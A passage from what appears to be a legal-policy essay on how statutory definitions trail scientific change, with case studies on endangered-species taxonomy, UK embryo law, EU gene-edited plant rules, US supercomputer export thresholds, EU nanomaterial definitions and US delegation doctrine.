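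In November 2017 the Pacific Legal Foundation, a property-rights law firm that had represented the plaintiffs in the coho case, petitioned both agencies to define "species" and "subspecies" by regulation. Schiff (2017) set out the firm's proposal in *A petition to resolve the Endangered Species Act taxonomy debate*. A species would be a reproductively isolated group, as under the biological species concept. A group would qualify as a subspecies only if at least 75 percent of individuals could be assigned correctly using genes or other biologically significant traits.

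Schiff argued that without definitions the agencies decide arbitrarily and landowners bear the costs. He also described a "numbers game", in which splitting one common species yields several rare ones that qualify for protection. He expected the new definitions to reduce the number of listings, which he thought would direct money to the populations that matter most. He acknowledged that neither term is purely scientific. The 75 percent line is a convention, like the IQ line at 70, and with two subspecies of equal size, guessing alone would be right half the time.

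A group of scientists, including the biologist Paul Ehrlich, opposed the petition. Schiff (2018), in *Is It a 'Species' or a 'Subspecies'?*, summarized their two main objections: scientists did not agree on any definition, and deciding case by case worked well enough. The first objection is in effect a warning against fixing one definition by regulation. An agency that adopted the biological concept this way would have to apply it until it amended the rule, even after specialists had come to prefer another concept, and so would have trouble using the best available science.

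Schiff replied that agencies regularly choose a side in scientific debates and that no environmental rule could survive if scientists had to be unanimous. He added that no taxonomist would defend a 75 percent test for one bird and a 95 percent test for another. He conceded that many scientists doubt that one definition of species can fit all living things, but he saw no such doubt about a single standard for birds or for primates.

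Schiff has the better argument on consistency within a group, and the Fish and Wildlife Service and National Marine Fisheries Service had made a similar one. In 1996, when some commenters wanted the agencies to judge population segments case by case, they answered that the affected public needed a general policy it could understand. But they kept the list of evidence open and promised detailed reasons for each decision, because they could not foresee every case. A similar standard for bird subspecies would give landowners some notice without tying the agencies to one percentage or one type of data. It would not have satisfied the petitioners, who wanted a definition strict enough to reduce listings. The agencies had not acted on the petition by October 2018.

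The recent changes to the Act's rules reduce the protection that a listing gives an animal, but leave open what a species is. In July 2026 the government narrowed the regulatory definition of "harm", as reported in the Associated Press' *Trump administration rolls back a key protection for imperiled wildlife* (2026). A week later it canceled the automatic protection of threatened species, according to ABC News' *US cancels automatic protections for imperiled animals as critics warn of extinctions* (2026). In *Trump Administration Guts Protections for Threatened Wildlife, Critical Habitat* (2026), the Center for Biological Diversity objected to that rule and to another, issued the same day, that makes it easier to leave land out of protected habitat.

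### When the dispute matters less

A scientific dispute over classification matters less in law when the legal category is wide enough to cover all the rival classifications and treats them the same way. Vertebrates come closest to this. *A total evidence approach justifies taxonomic splitting of the endangered Pecos gambusia* (Portnoy, Bretzing-Tungate and colleagues, 2025) proposed dividing a small fish of Texas and New Mexico into three species. The fish was already endangered as one species, and each of the three would be rarer still, so the split is not a good reason to remove protection.

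Invertebrates cannot be listed as population segments, because Congress reserved that category for vertebrates. *Physella natricina*, a snail from the Snake River in Idaho, is on the endangered list. As *Molecular species delimitation refines the taxonomy of native and nonnative physinine snails* recounts, one team examined thousands of specimens and concluded that the snail belonged to a common species found around the world. Another team replied that it was distinct and that the first team had been looking at a different snail. The snail's protection, unlike the darter's, therefore depends on which team is right.

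Even for vertebrates, being classified as a population rather than a full species makes a difference, because only a population must pass the significance test. The Center for Biological Diversity counts 21 species that the government has delisted since 1973 because new research showed that they were not valid species or belonged to a larger, more common one.

The wide category also gives the agency more discretion to withdraw protection. Ballotpedia's *Distinct population segment* notes that in March 2007 the Fish and Wildlife Service declared the grizzly bears around Yellowstone a distinct population segment and took them off the list the same day. A judge restored their protection in 2009. The agency tried again in 2017 and lost again, partly because it had not considered how delisting the Yellowstone bears would affect the remaining listed bears. In January 2025 it rejected requests from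 Montana and Wyoming to treat their bears as separate segments and delist them, and proposed a single segment covering Washington and parts of Idaho, Montana and Wyoming. None of these boundaries resulted from a new finding about what a grizzly bear is.

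## Embryos and genetically modified organisms: definitions tied to a technique

Some laws, unlike the Endangered Species Act, define a thing by how people make it. When somebody finds another way to make it, the law may not clearly cover the result. This happened to British law on human embryos in 2001 and to EU law on genetically modified crops in 2018.

The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* set up a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), and made it a crime to create or keep a human embryo outside the body without its licence. The Act defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete" and also included an egg in the process of fertilisation. Defining embryos by fertilisation seemed harmless in 1990 because nobody had made a human embryo any other way.

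Then in 1996 Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep by cell nuclear replacement. They replaced the nucleus of an unfertilised egg, which holds most of the egg's DNA, with the nucleus of a cell from an adult sheep. An electric pulse started the egg dividing. The technique uses no sperm, so there is no fertilisation. Researchers hoped to use it with human eggs to obtain stem cells that matched a patient.

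### The Quintavalle case

The British government assumed that the HFEA could license such research. Bruno Quintavalle, a campaigner for the Pro-Life Alliance, went to court to show that it could not. His case first came up on January 26, 2001, the same day, according to Hansard, that new regulations on embryo research were approved. He argued that a cloned embryo was not an embryo under the Act. That was an odd position for an opponent of cloning, because winning would leave cloning unregulated. But a win would also force Parliament to consider the subject again.

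On November 15, 2001, in *Regina (on the Application of Bruno Quintavalle on Behalf of Pro-Life Alliance)*, Mr Justice Crane agreed with him, holding that the Act required fertilisation and that a cloned cell had not undergone it. Nothing in the Act now stopped a doctor from placing a cloned embryo in a woman's womb, and an Italian fertility specialist talked of coming to Britain to do so. Parliament passed the Human Reproductive Cloning Act, which became law 19 days after the ruling, on December 4. The new Act created a single offence, punishable by up to ten years in prison, of placing in a woman a human embryo "created otherwise than by fertilisation", and left cloning for research uncontrolled.

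The Court of Appeal reversed Crane's ruling in January 2002. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, unanimously took the same view in March 2003, in *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle*.

Lord Bingham gave the leading opinion. The case summary *R v S of S for Health ex parte Quintavalle* quotes his description of the court's task as giving effect to Parliament's purpose "within the permissible bounds of interpretation". Parliament had wanted to control the creation and use of live human embryos outside the body. It could not have meant to leave out those made without fertilisation, because it did not know that anyone could make them. Bingham therefore read "where fertilisation is complete" as fixing when an embryo began to count as one, not as a condition every embryo had to meet.

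Lord Bingham took his test from Lord Wilberforce's dissent in a 1981 case about nurses and a method of abortion unknown when Parliament legalised abortion in 1967. A court may apply an old statute to new facts if they are of the same kind as those Parliament dealt with, or if the statute has a clear purpose that only the extension can fulfil. The court may not ask what Parliament would have done if it had thought of the case. Bingham gave the example of an old Act about dogs, which a court could never apply to cats but could apply to an animal that people only later came to regard as a dog. A cloned embryo passed this test because, once it exists, it is much the same organism as one created by fertilisation. Lord Steyn added that courts should generally treat statutes as "always speaking", and so apply them to present-day conditions.

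Quintavalle also argued that if cloned embryos were embryos under the Act, Parliament had banned making them, because the Act forbade the HFEA to license "replacing a nucleus of a cell of an embryo". The Lords answered that cloning replaces the nucleus of an egg, and an unfertilised egg is not an embryo. The Progress Educational Trust commentary *Shoddy judgement from Law Lords* objected that Parliament "knew everything it needed to know about cloning" in 1990 and had tried to outlaw it.

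The critic had a point about consistency, because the Lords interpreted the definition according to its purpose but the ban literally. The Lords could reply that both readings served the same purpose of putting embryo research under a licensing body. The same charity's *Interpreting the House of Lords decision on cloning* pointed out that the opposite ruling would have left cloning effectively unregulated, except for reproduction. It is hard to believe that Parliament wanted strict control of fertilised embryos and none of cloned ones.

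Bingham's reading of the text is less convincing. The Act already counted an egg in the process of fertilisation as an embryo, so the words "where fertilisation is complete" added little as a marker of when an egg becomes an embryo. A speech published by the UK Supreme Court quotes Lord Reid's 1975 view that judges are "seeking the meaning of the words which Parliament used". Crane's ruling was the natural result of that approach. The Lords' reading also widened a crime, and a scientist who had relied on the plain words would have had little warning.

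### How far a court can stretch a word

The Lords had an easier case in 2005, because Parliament had chosen an open word and they had no awkward phrase to explain away. The Act let the HFEA license tests for whether an embryo was "suitable" to place in a woman, and the Hashmi family wanted a child whose tissue would match that of their sick son. The Lords held that "suitable" was broad enough to cover tissue matching. According to Progress Educational Trust's *What the House of Lords Hashmi ruling really means*, they thought Parliament had created a regulator so that the regulator could make informed and fairly quick judgments as technology developed.

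In *British Pregnancy Advisory Service v Secretary of State for Health* (2011), Mr Justice Supperstone of the High Court refused to update a different law, the Abortion Act. The Act requires treatment to take place in a hospital or another approved place. The charity argued that this requirement covered only the prescription of abortion drugs, so women could take the second dose at home. But Parliament had made the health secretary, not the medical profession, responsible for approving the place. Judges have less reason to update a statute that already names someone who can adapt it.

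### Parliament removes fertilisation

Parliament rewrote the definition in the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008*. The official notes explain that the law should cover all live human embryos "regardless of the manner of their creation". The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* now defines an embryo as "a live human embryo", and the definition includes an egg undergoing fertilisation or "any other process capable of resulting in an embryo". A separate category covers mixtures of human and animal material.

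The new text removes the method from the definition but doesn't explain what an embryo is. Parliament therefore allowed the health secretary to make regulations that treat other specified things as embryos if developments in science or medicine make this necessary or desirable. Those things must contain no animal DNA, and both Houses must first approve a draft of the regulations.

Parliament kept the fertilisation requirement only in the rule on which embryos a clinic may place in a womb. A "permitted embryo" must come from an egg fertilised by sperm, and its DNA must be unaltered (a later exception allows the replacement of faulty mitochondria). This rule replaced the emergency statute of 2001. Naming a technique is useful here because a clinic may not place an embryo made by a new method in a womb until Parliament allows it. The 1990 definition had instead used fertilisation to define which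 embryos the law regulated. A law that regulates only what people make by a named technique, whether that is fertilisation or a particular way of training AI models, does not cover what they make by a new one.

### Embryo models

Since 2021, researchers have used human stem cells, without an egg or sperm, to grow structures that resemble early embryos. These stem cell-based embryo models help them study miscarriage and the first weeks of pregnancy. In 2023 a team at the Weizmann Institute in Israel grew models with many features of an embryo 14 days after fertilisation. Nobody has shown that a human embryo model could develop into a baby.

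The British definition does not clearly cover embryo models. Its words about "any other process" apply only to eggs, and the models start without one. *Quintavalle* established that the method of creation does not matter, but it did not settle whether a particular model is a live human embryo. Scientists agree on how they grew the model but may still disagree on whether it is an embryo, since they have no settled view of which features make something an embryo.

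British researchers have treated current models as outside the Act. On that reading, the Act's ban on placing the wrong kind of embryo in a woman doesn't cover them either. The health secretary could extend the definition of an embryo by regulation, but models would then be subject to rules designed for embryos from fertility clinics. One of these rules forbids keeping an embryo for more than 14 days after the process of creating it began. The Weizmann models reached the equivalent of day 14 after about eight days in culture, so days since creation would not be a reliable measure of their development.

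Australia's definition is broader. Since 2006 its statutes have defined a human embryo as a discrete entity that arises either from fertilisation or from "any other process that initiates organised development" of an entity with a human genome. In the second case, the entity must have the potential to develop at least to the appearance of the primitive streak, a line of cells that forms at around 14 days. In 2021, scientists at Monash University reported turning adult skin cells into models of a five-day embryo. The national licensing committee decided that these were embryos, so the work needed a licence.

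The Australian definition therefore resolved a question that the British one left open. It covers new methods without amendment because it is based on an entity's potential, which is more relevant than its origin. But potential is hard to test. The direct way to find out whether a model can reach the primitive streak is to let it grow, and the researcher needs to know beforehand whether that requires a licence. The definition may also cover models that could never become a fetus, since a model might reach the streak and then stop developing.

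Recent proposals have mostly treated the models as a separate category. In July 2024 Cambridge Reproduction, a university research network, and the Progress Educational Trust published a voluntary British code. It set up a committee to review projects, forbade transferring a model into the womb of a woman or an animal, and asked researchers to justify a time limit for each project instead of fixing a common one. In November 2024 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent advisory body, recommended putting the ban on transfer into law. In 2025 the International Society for Stem Cell Research revised its guidelines, dropping its distinction between "integrated" models, which contain the tissues needed for the whole embryo and its support, and "non-integrated" ones. It asked for oversight of all three-dimensional models and opposed growing any to the point of viability. The distinction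 had lasted only four years, which suggests that Parliament was wise not to write a similar one into a statute.

### Old and new mutations

The EU's 2001 directive defined a genetically modified organism (GMO) as one whose genetic material has been altered "in a way that does not occur naturally by mating and/or natural recombination". Its annexes listed which techniques counted and which did not. Before releasing a GMO, companies needed a risk assessment and authorisation. They also had to label and trace it.

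One exempt technique was mutagenesis, which changes a plant's own DNA, whereas transgenesis inserts genes from another organism. Breeders had practised mutagenesis for decades by exposing seeds to radiation or chemicals, which cause random mutations, and keeping the plants they liked. After 2012, the gene-editing tool CRISPR let them change the DNA at a chosen place. This was also mutagenesis in the ordinary scientific sense.

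Confédération paysanne, a French farmers' union, and other groups argued that the exemption should not cover the new methods. The French court hearing their case referred the question to the Court of Justice, which ruled on July 25, 2018, in Case C-528/16. It first held that all organisms produced by mutagenesis are GMOs, because the technique alters genetic material in a way that does not occur naturally. It then interpreted the exemption in light of the directive's preamble, which refers to techniques with a long safety record. The new methods had no such record, and the Court thought their risks might be similar to those of transgenesis. It also relied on the precautionary principle, under which the EU may act against a serious risk before scientists have proved it.

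Many plant scientists were furious. EU Law Analysis (2018) quotes Stefan Jansson, a Swedish researcher who was growing an edited cabbage and wondered whether he had to dig it up: "Yesterday it wasn't a GMO, and now it's a GMO." Scientists also found it strange that radiation, which causes many unknown mutations in a plant, was exempt while a single planned change needed years of assessment.

This is a good objection to the policy but a weaker one to the judgment. A court interpreting an exemption based on experience can reasonably ask how much experience there is. Like the Lords, the judges relied on the law's purpose to keep a new technique within its scope when a literal reading would have left it out. British scientists welcomed the Lords' decision because the HFEA could license their work, whereas European breeders faced an authorisation process so slow and expensive that most expected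 to give up.

The ruling also left unclear how far the exemption for older methods extended. The Court did not confirm until February 2023 that it can cover radiation and chemicals applied to plant cells in a dish. Enforcement was even harder. The European Union's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) acknowledges in its preamble that laboratories cannot tell some edited plants from natural mutants, because the DNA is identical. As with delta-8 THC, an inspector would need records, in this case the breeder's, to determine how the plant was produced.

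### Counting changes to the genome

The European Commission published a study in 2021 and proposed a new law in July 2023. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, adopted it on June 17, 2026, as Regulation 2026/1388. It came into force on July 16, 2026, but will apply only from July 17, 2028. Until then, edited plants remain under the old rules.

The regulation covers plants made by targeted mutagenesis or by cisgenesis, which inserts DNA from the breeders' gene pool (the species itself and others it can cross with). It sorts these plants into two categories according to the changes in the finished plant. Category 1 plants are treated as equivalent to conventional ones and are exempt from almost all GMO rules, while Category 2 plants still need authorisation.

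| Kind of change | Limit for category 1 |
|---|---|
| Targeted substitution or insertion | 20 nucleotides (DNA letters) each |
| Targeted deletion | Any length |
| Targeted changes within one protein-coding sequence | Three, ignoring introns and regulatory sequences |
| DNA from the breeders' gene pool | Any length, if continuous and not interrupting one of the plant's own genes, unless the resulting combination already occurs in the pool |
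| All changes together | 20 for each copy of the basic genome |

The last limit rises with the number of genome copies a plant has. An ordinary plant with two copies may have up to 40 changes, while bread wheat, with six, may have up to 120.

These numbers are a proxy for what nature or ordinary breeding could produce, which is in turn a proxy for safety. The limit of 20 nucleotides isn't meant to mark the point at which a plant becomes more dangerous. ANSES, the French food safety agency, objected in 2023 that the proposed limits lacked a sound scientific basis and did not address risk, since a small change can have a large effect. The European Food Safety Authority replied in 2024 that changes of these types and numbers do occur through natural or random mutation, so the risks were comparable. That is a fair answer if the aim is to treat similar plants alike, but it doesn't prove that either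 the edited plants or the conventional ones are safe.

Under the reform, the technique used to make a plant still decides whether it enters the scheme. Plants made by some other new method stay under the 2001 directive, as do all edited animals and microbes. Law firm Osborne Clarke describes the reform as a move to regulating edited plants by their final genetic make-up instead of how they were made, which is only partly true.

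The regulation also excludes from category 1 any plant that its developer meant to make tolerant to herbicides or able to produce a known insecticide. According to the preamble, herbicide-tolerant crops can cause resistant weeds "regardless of the breeding technique", yet the rule does not affect a conventionally bred crop with the same trait. The regulation also bars organic farmers from using category 1 plants, although it treats these plants as equivalent to conventional ones. These were choices about what kind of farming to encourage, which counting nucleotides could not settle.

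The drafters separated the two kinds of question well. The Commission may change the numerical limits, but only after publishing evidence that the limits no longer reflect what occurs in nature or conventional breeding. Either Parliament or the Council can block the change. The Commission cannot change the list of excluded traits. Breeders also get an official decision on a plant's category before they release it, so they do not have to rely on their own count.

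England, no longer bound by EU law, moved faster with its Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act of 2023. The Act's test is whether traditional breeding or natural processes could have produced the change, with no numerical limit. It extends in principle to animals. The system for plants opened in November 2025.

### Rescue or repair

| Measure | Time taken | What it settled | What it left open |
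|---|---|---|---|
| Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001 | 19 days after the High Court ruling | Placing a cloned embryo in a woman is a crime | Cloning for research |
| British appeal courts | Nine weeks, then 14 months to the final ruling | Cloned embryos need a licence | Other new methods |
| 2008 amendment | Seven years after the High Court ruling | The method of creation doesn't matter | What an embryo is |
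| Court of Justice, 2018 | 21 months after the French court's question | Gene-edited plants are GMOs | Which older methods are exempt |
| EU regulation, 2026 | Nearly eight years after the 2018 ruling, ten until it applies | A numerical test for edited plants | Animals, microbes and other techniques |

Courts usually fixed these definitions faster than legislatures did, but the fastest fix came from Parliament. Legislators close a gap that looks dangerous much faster than they relax a rule that is too strict. Parliament's emergency statute banned one act that the High Court had left lawful and almost everyone opposed. The Court of Justice left edited crops under strict control, so delay put breeders at a disadvantage but alarmed nobody else.

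When a court repairs a statutory definition by interpreting it, the new reading applies immediately and retroactively, because judges declare what the statute meant all along. This is useful in an emergency but uncomfortable in criminal law. A court can also act only when somebody brings a case. The House of Commons Select Committee on Science and Technology's *Fifth Report* noted that several legal challenges had centered on the interpretation of the 1990 Act, and each settled only the point in dispute.

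Judges also had to use texts written before the technique existed to infer what legislators wanted. The Lords could do this with some confidence because the 1990 Act plainly aimed at control. But only Parliament could decide whether Britain should allow cloning for research and set new conditions for it, and in 2008 it debated the whole subject before voting. The European legislators could likewise weigh organic farming and herbicide use against the interests of breeders, which the Court of Justice had no authority to do.

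## Supercomputers and nanomaterials: numerical thresholds for a moving technology

The EU's limits on edited plants depend on what nature and conventional breeding can produce, which changes slowly. In the 1990s, the United States tried to set numerical limits on exports of computers, which were getting much faster every year. It wanted to keep machines that could help design nuclear weapons and missiles away from countries such as China and Russia, while letting manufacturers sell business computers there. These export rules are the closest precedent for AI laws that apply above 10^25 or 10^26 operations of training compute, because both use a measure of computation as a proxy for danger.

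### Millions of theoretical operations per second

The government scored each computer in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994) set out the calculation. An exporter calculated how fast each processing element could do arithmetic, adjusted that rate for the length of the numbers it handled, and combined the results for the whole machine. The exporter could do this from the design, without running the computer. The General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, noted in *Export Controls* (1998) that a higher score meant more raw speed but did not show how well a machine would perform a particular task.

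At first the MTOPS score defined a supercomputer. *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Supercomputer Export Controls* (1991), which the White House issued after talks with Japan, set the threshold at 195. From January 1996 the Commerce Department sorted countries into four tiers. Tier 3 had 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Civilian buyers there could get machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a license, but the limit for military buyers was 2,000.

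| Announced | MTOPS | What the level decided | Notification level under the 1997 statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | What counted as a supercomputer | None |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | What counted as a supercomputer | None |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Licenses for civilian buyers in Tier 3 | 2,000 from November 1997 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Licenses for civilian buyers in Tier 3 | 6,500 from early 2000 |
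| February 2000 | 20,000 | Licenses for civilian buyers in Tier 3 | 12,500 from August 2000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Licenses for all buyers in Tier 3 | 28,000 from February 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Licenses for all buyers in Tier 3 | 85,000 from March 2001 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Licenses for all buyers in Tier 3 | 190,000 from March 2002 |

*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) gives the fullest chronology, although it dates the 195 level to 1992. Every license level and supercomputer definition except the 12,300 level of July 1999 also appears in a GAO report or an official notice, such as the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), which put the 28,000 level into the regulations.

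The threshold rose from 195 to 190,000 in 127 months, a factor of 974, which means it doubled about every 13 months. Those two numbers are different kinds of threshold, but the license level for civilian buyers in Tier 3 rose at a similar rate, doubling about every 15 months between 1996 and 2002. The increases were very uneven. The civilian level stayed the same for three and a half years, then rose about 27-fold in the next two and a half.

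### A number in a statute

Congress wrote one of these numbers into law in November 1997, after American computers had reportedly turned up at a Russian nuclear weapons center and a Chinese military research institute. The statute required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before sending a computer of more than 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. If any of five senior officials objected within ten days, the exporter needed a license.

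The President could set a new level, but only after sending Congress a report and waiting 180 days. The report had to cover whether other countries sold such computers, all the military uses of machines at the new level, and what those uses meant for national security. If computers improved as fast as the thresholds rose, they became almost 40 percent more powerful during each wait. In 2000 senators proposed an amendment, printed in the Congressional Record, to cut the wait to 60 days, and Congress enacted the change that October.

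Business computers soon exceeded the threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Report* (1999) said that Tier 3 countries received 390 computers above 2,000 MTOPS in the first reporting year, and that exports had grown more than expected. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) recorded that by August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor alone scored between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS. A four-processor machine due within months would reach about 24,000. The notification level rose to 12,500 on August 14, and on August 30 the President sent Congress the report for the next increase.

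The reports to Congress were thin. The August 2000 report covered 22 military uses, while a government-sponsored study listed 172 that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. Officials had chosen 28,000 because manufacturers expected to sell a 26,000-MTOPS machine widely by early 2001. For the 2002 increase, they relied on a forecast that ten companies would soon sell servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that only one of the ten was making such a server. Commerce had not studied the market itself because officials thought the industry had already made its case informally.

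Regulators have good reason to follow the market, since a license requirement does little when a buyer can get the same machine elsewhere. But a computer remains just as useful to a weapons designer when its price falls. A 2001 Energy Department report, which GAO cited, concluded that machines with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would significantly help China's nuclear designers. The threshold had begun as a proxy for danger, but defense officials told GAO that the 190,000 MTOPS level was based on the market and what they thought they could control, not on military uses.

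### Clusters

A buyer who could not get a supercomputer could link many ordinary computers to work on one problem. By May 1999, engineers had used readily available parts to build clusters that scored up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the licensing threshold that the President announced the following year. One research center in India that used clusters was on the U.S. government's list of risky buyers. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory warned that ignoring clusters gave "a false sense of security".

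GAO concluded in 2000 that MTOPS was "outdated and invalid" for deciding which computers needed a license. The score depended mainly on a processor's clock rate. It did not measure how quickly the processor could fetch data from memory or how fast the parts of a machine could exchange results, which often limit large calculations. Commerce's technical advisers had examined three other measures, and GAO found that none would solve the problem of clusters.

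Officials disagreed about how much clusters mattered. The State Department argued in 2002 that they had made high-performance computing impossible to control. A Defense Department analysis had found the year before that a cluster did not match a stand-alone supercomputer, and GAO added that some countries had struggled to build and run clusters. Both sides could be right, because a cluster does well on a problem that splits into separate pieces and badly on one whose pieces must constantly exchange data. The metric could therefore give the same score to two machines of very different military value, which was another fault in it. A higher threshold would lift controls on clusters, which nobody could stop anyway, but also on supercomputers that the buyers could not make for themselves.

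Replacing the metric was harder than raising the threshold, because it required new legislation. In January 2001 President Bill Clinton said he supported ending the controls because there was no meaningful standard, but the 1997 statute required him to keep them. In 2002 Commerce Secretary Donald Evans told GAO that "statutory change is needed to replace or eliminate the MTOPS control metric". Supporters of MTOPS argued that an imperfect measure was better than none, and in May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the statute.

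### A new metric

The government changed the metric in April 2006, after the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 countries that coordinate export controls, agreed to the change. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) introduced adjusted peak performance, measured in weighted teraflops (WT). A teraflop is a trillion floating-point operations per second. The new formula counted only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more, which scientific simulations need. It multiplied the speed by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and by 0.3 for all others.

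The new license level was 0.75 WT. A vector machine reached it at about 0.83 teraflops and a machine with ordinary processors at 2.5, so regulators could now treat the two kinds differently, which no MTOPS threshold had allowed. They also stopped trying to control many clusters, citing Chinese clusters among the world's fastest computers as proof that such power was available abroad. The bureau expected license applications to fall by about 90 percent, a drop of only six in half a year.

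The change of units also hid a large increase in the threshold. The bureau converted some of its lower limits by finding a chip that scored at the old limit and applying the new formula to it, so that 6,500 MTOPS became 0.0015 WT. At that rate, 190,000 MTOPS would have become roughly 0.04 WT. The new threshold for ordinary processors was therefore about 17 times as high as the old one.

President George W. Bush changed the unit without Congress amending the statute. The law let him set a new "composite theoretical performance level", the formal name for an MTOPS score, and he used that power to adopt a level in a different unit (Bureau of Industry and Security, *White House Announcement of February 3, 2006*). McLoughlin and Fergusson had thought he might need Congress's approval. The 2024 printing of *Title 50* of the U.S. Code still gives the level as 2,000 MTOPS or whatever the President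 has since set.

Other outdated thresholds remained in the rules by oversight. One rule exempted computers of 500 MTOPS or less from a separate requirement to notify Congress. From 1998 the exemption had no effect, because the controls started at 2,000 MTOPS, but officials "repeatedly overlooked" it until 2006.

The new metric lasted much longer than its first threshold, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) was still revising rules based on it seventeen years later. But it was a poor measure of AI hardware because it excluded arithmetic on short numbers, which AI developers later used for most of their model training. Its designers had left this arithmetic out because cheap chips did so much of it for multimedia that it inflated their scores. When Commerce restricted AI chips in October 2022, it wrote a separate test that counted operations on short numbers but covered only chips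 that also had fast connections to other chips. Nvidia, the leading manufacturer, then sold China a version with slower connections and similar computing power. A year later Commerce dropped the connection test and added one for computing power per unit of chip area.

### Half the particles, by number

The EU had a different problem with nanomaterials, because particle sizes don't increase every year as computer speeds do. Very small particles can behave differently from larger pieces of the same substance, partly because they have more surface area relative to their volume. In October 2011 the European Commission recommended a common definition for EU laws. Under it, a material was a nanomaterial if at least 50 percent of its particles, by number, had one or more dimensions between 1 and 100 nanometers (billionths of a meter).

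Neither figure marked a point where the risk changed. The Commission's scientific committee had advised that 100 nanometers was a common convention, with no scientific evidence for that exact value. For the share of particles, the committee suggested 0.15 percent on statistical grounds. The Commission proposed 1 percent in its draft but adopted 50 percent in the final text, because a low threshold would have covered a great many ordinary materials. The chemical industry's international council had wanted 10 percent by weight. The Commission had to decide how many products warranted extra scrutiny, and toxicologists could not have settled that for it.

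Measuring a powder's nanoparticle content by number and by weight can give very different results. Suppose half the grains are 50 nanometers across and half are 2,000. The large grains are 40 times as wide, so each has 64,000 times the volume. The nanoparticles then make up half the grains but less than 0.002 percent of the weight, so the powder meets the 2011 definition, which is based on number, and falls far short of the industry's, which is based on weight.

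The small grains are also hard to count. Methods that bounce light off particles in a liquid mostly detect the large ones, which scatter far more light. An electron microscope shows individual grains, but a technician can measure only a tiny sample of them. Particles stick together in clumps, and the definition requires counting the grains inside each clump, even though the edges of those grains may not be visible.

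The Commission promised to review the definition by December 2014 and said the review should look particularly at whether to raise or lower the 50 percent threshold. Its research center finished the technical groundwork in 2015, but the Commission took until June 2022, seven and a half years past its deadline, to adopt a revised definition that kept both main numbers.

| Feature | 2011 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
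| Size range | 1 to 100 nanometers | Same |
| Share of particles | 50 percent, or as little as 1 percent where special concerns justified it | 50 percent in all cases |
| What counts as a particle | Any minute piece of matter with defined boundaries | Solid particles only, and no single molecules |
| Materials thinner than 1 nanometer | Three named carbon materials | Any long, thin or plate-like particle of that kind |
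| Surface area for each cubic centimeter | Above 60 square meters, a material could qualify | Below 6 square meters, a material cannot qualify |

The last row fixes the problem with the powder. A sphere's surface area divided by its volume equals six divided by its diameter, which is 60 square meters per cubic centimeter for a 100-nanometer sphere and 6 for a 1,000-nanometer sphere. The powder has only about 3, so the 2022 definition excludes it.

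The delay mattered because the EU put the 2011 wording into the annexes of its main chemicals regulation in 2018, four years after the review was due. A Commission recommendation does not bind anyone until legislators use it, so the 2022 recommendation did not change that wording by itself.

### A stale number and a stale metric

Updating an outdated threshold works only if the metric still puts things in the right order. If every supercomputer that worried the Pentagon had scored higher than every office server, officials could have kept the two apart by raising the threshold each year. The metric itself is out of date when it puts things in the wrong order or gives the same score to things that the law should treat differently. MTOPS did this with clusters and vector machines, so no threshold could separate them.

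The EU definition has the same fault, as the powder shows. If the Commission had raised the threshold from 50 to 90 percent, a mixture in which nanoparticles made up 95 percent of the grains but only about 0.03 percent of the weight would still have met it. The Commission had to add a second measurement to exclude such materials, although its review clause had focused mainly on the percentage.

Regulators easily notice an outdated threshold, because license applications pile up for products that anyone can buy. They can miss an outdated metric for years if they only ask whether the threshold should go up. To find one, they need to check whether products with similar scores pose similar risks, which the reports to Congress on computer exports never did. A new metric also takes longer to agree on than a new threshold. In 1995, experts advising Commerce and Defense called MTOPS a poor basis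 for export controls, but the government kept using it for another ten years.

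## Who may change a definition, and how often it is reviewed

How fast a definition can follow the science depends heavily on who can change it. The 1997 computer statute let the President raise the export threshold, but officials believed for years that only Congress could replace the metric. A legislature can keep the power to change a definition, give it to an agency, or adopt a text that somebody outside government maintains. It can also require whoever holds that power to review the definition by set deadlines.

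### The intelligible principle

The US Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, and the Supreme Court has long held that Congress may not pass it on. But Congress may let an agency decide how to carry out a law. Since 1928, the Court has tested whether a statute stays within this rule by asking if it contains an "intelligible principle", meaning a general policy for the agency to follow and boundaries it may not cross. The Harvard Law Review's comment *FCC v. Consumers' Research* notes that the Court has struck down statutes for failing this test only twice, both times in 1935.

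The Court's latest ruling on the test concerned a definition that Congress meant to change over time. Telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidizes service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. In 1996 Congress defined this "universal service" as "an evolving level of telecommunications services" and told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to establish the level periodically. Consumers' Research, a nonprofit, argued that this let the FCC redefine its own program as it liked.

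The Court disagreed by six votes to three in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Justice Elena Kagan wrote that if Congress had defined universal service as a landline in every home, the program would have become obsolete long ago. Congress instead let the list of services change but fixed the criteria for choosing them. A service must be essential to education, health or safety, most residential customers must already subscribe to it, and it must be affordable.

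The dissenters pointed out that the statute requires the FCC only to "consider" some of these criteria, so the agency might trade one off against another. Kagan read each criterion as mandatory, and the government's lawyer had told the Court the same. The FCC therefore kept its power, but in a narrower form.

Kagan also repeated an older rule that the more power Congress gives an agency, the more guidance it must provide. Congress needs to give little guidance when it asks an agency to define a country grain elevator, but it must give more when the agency's decision will affect the whole economy.

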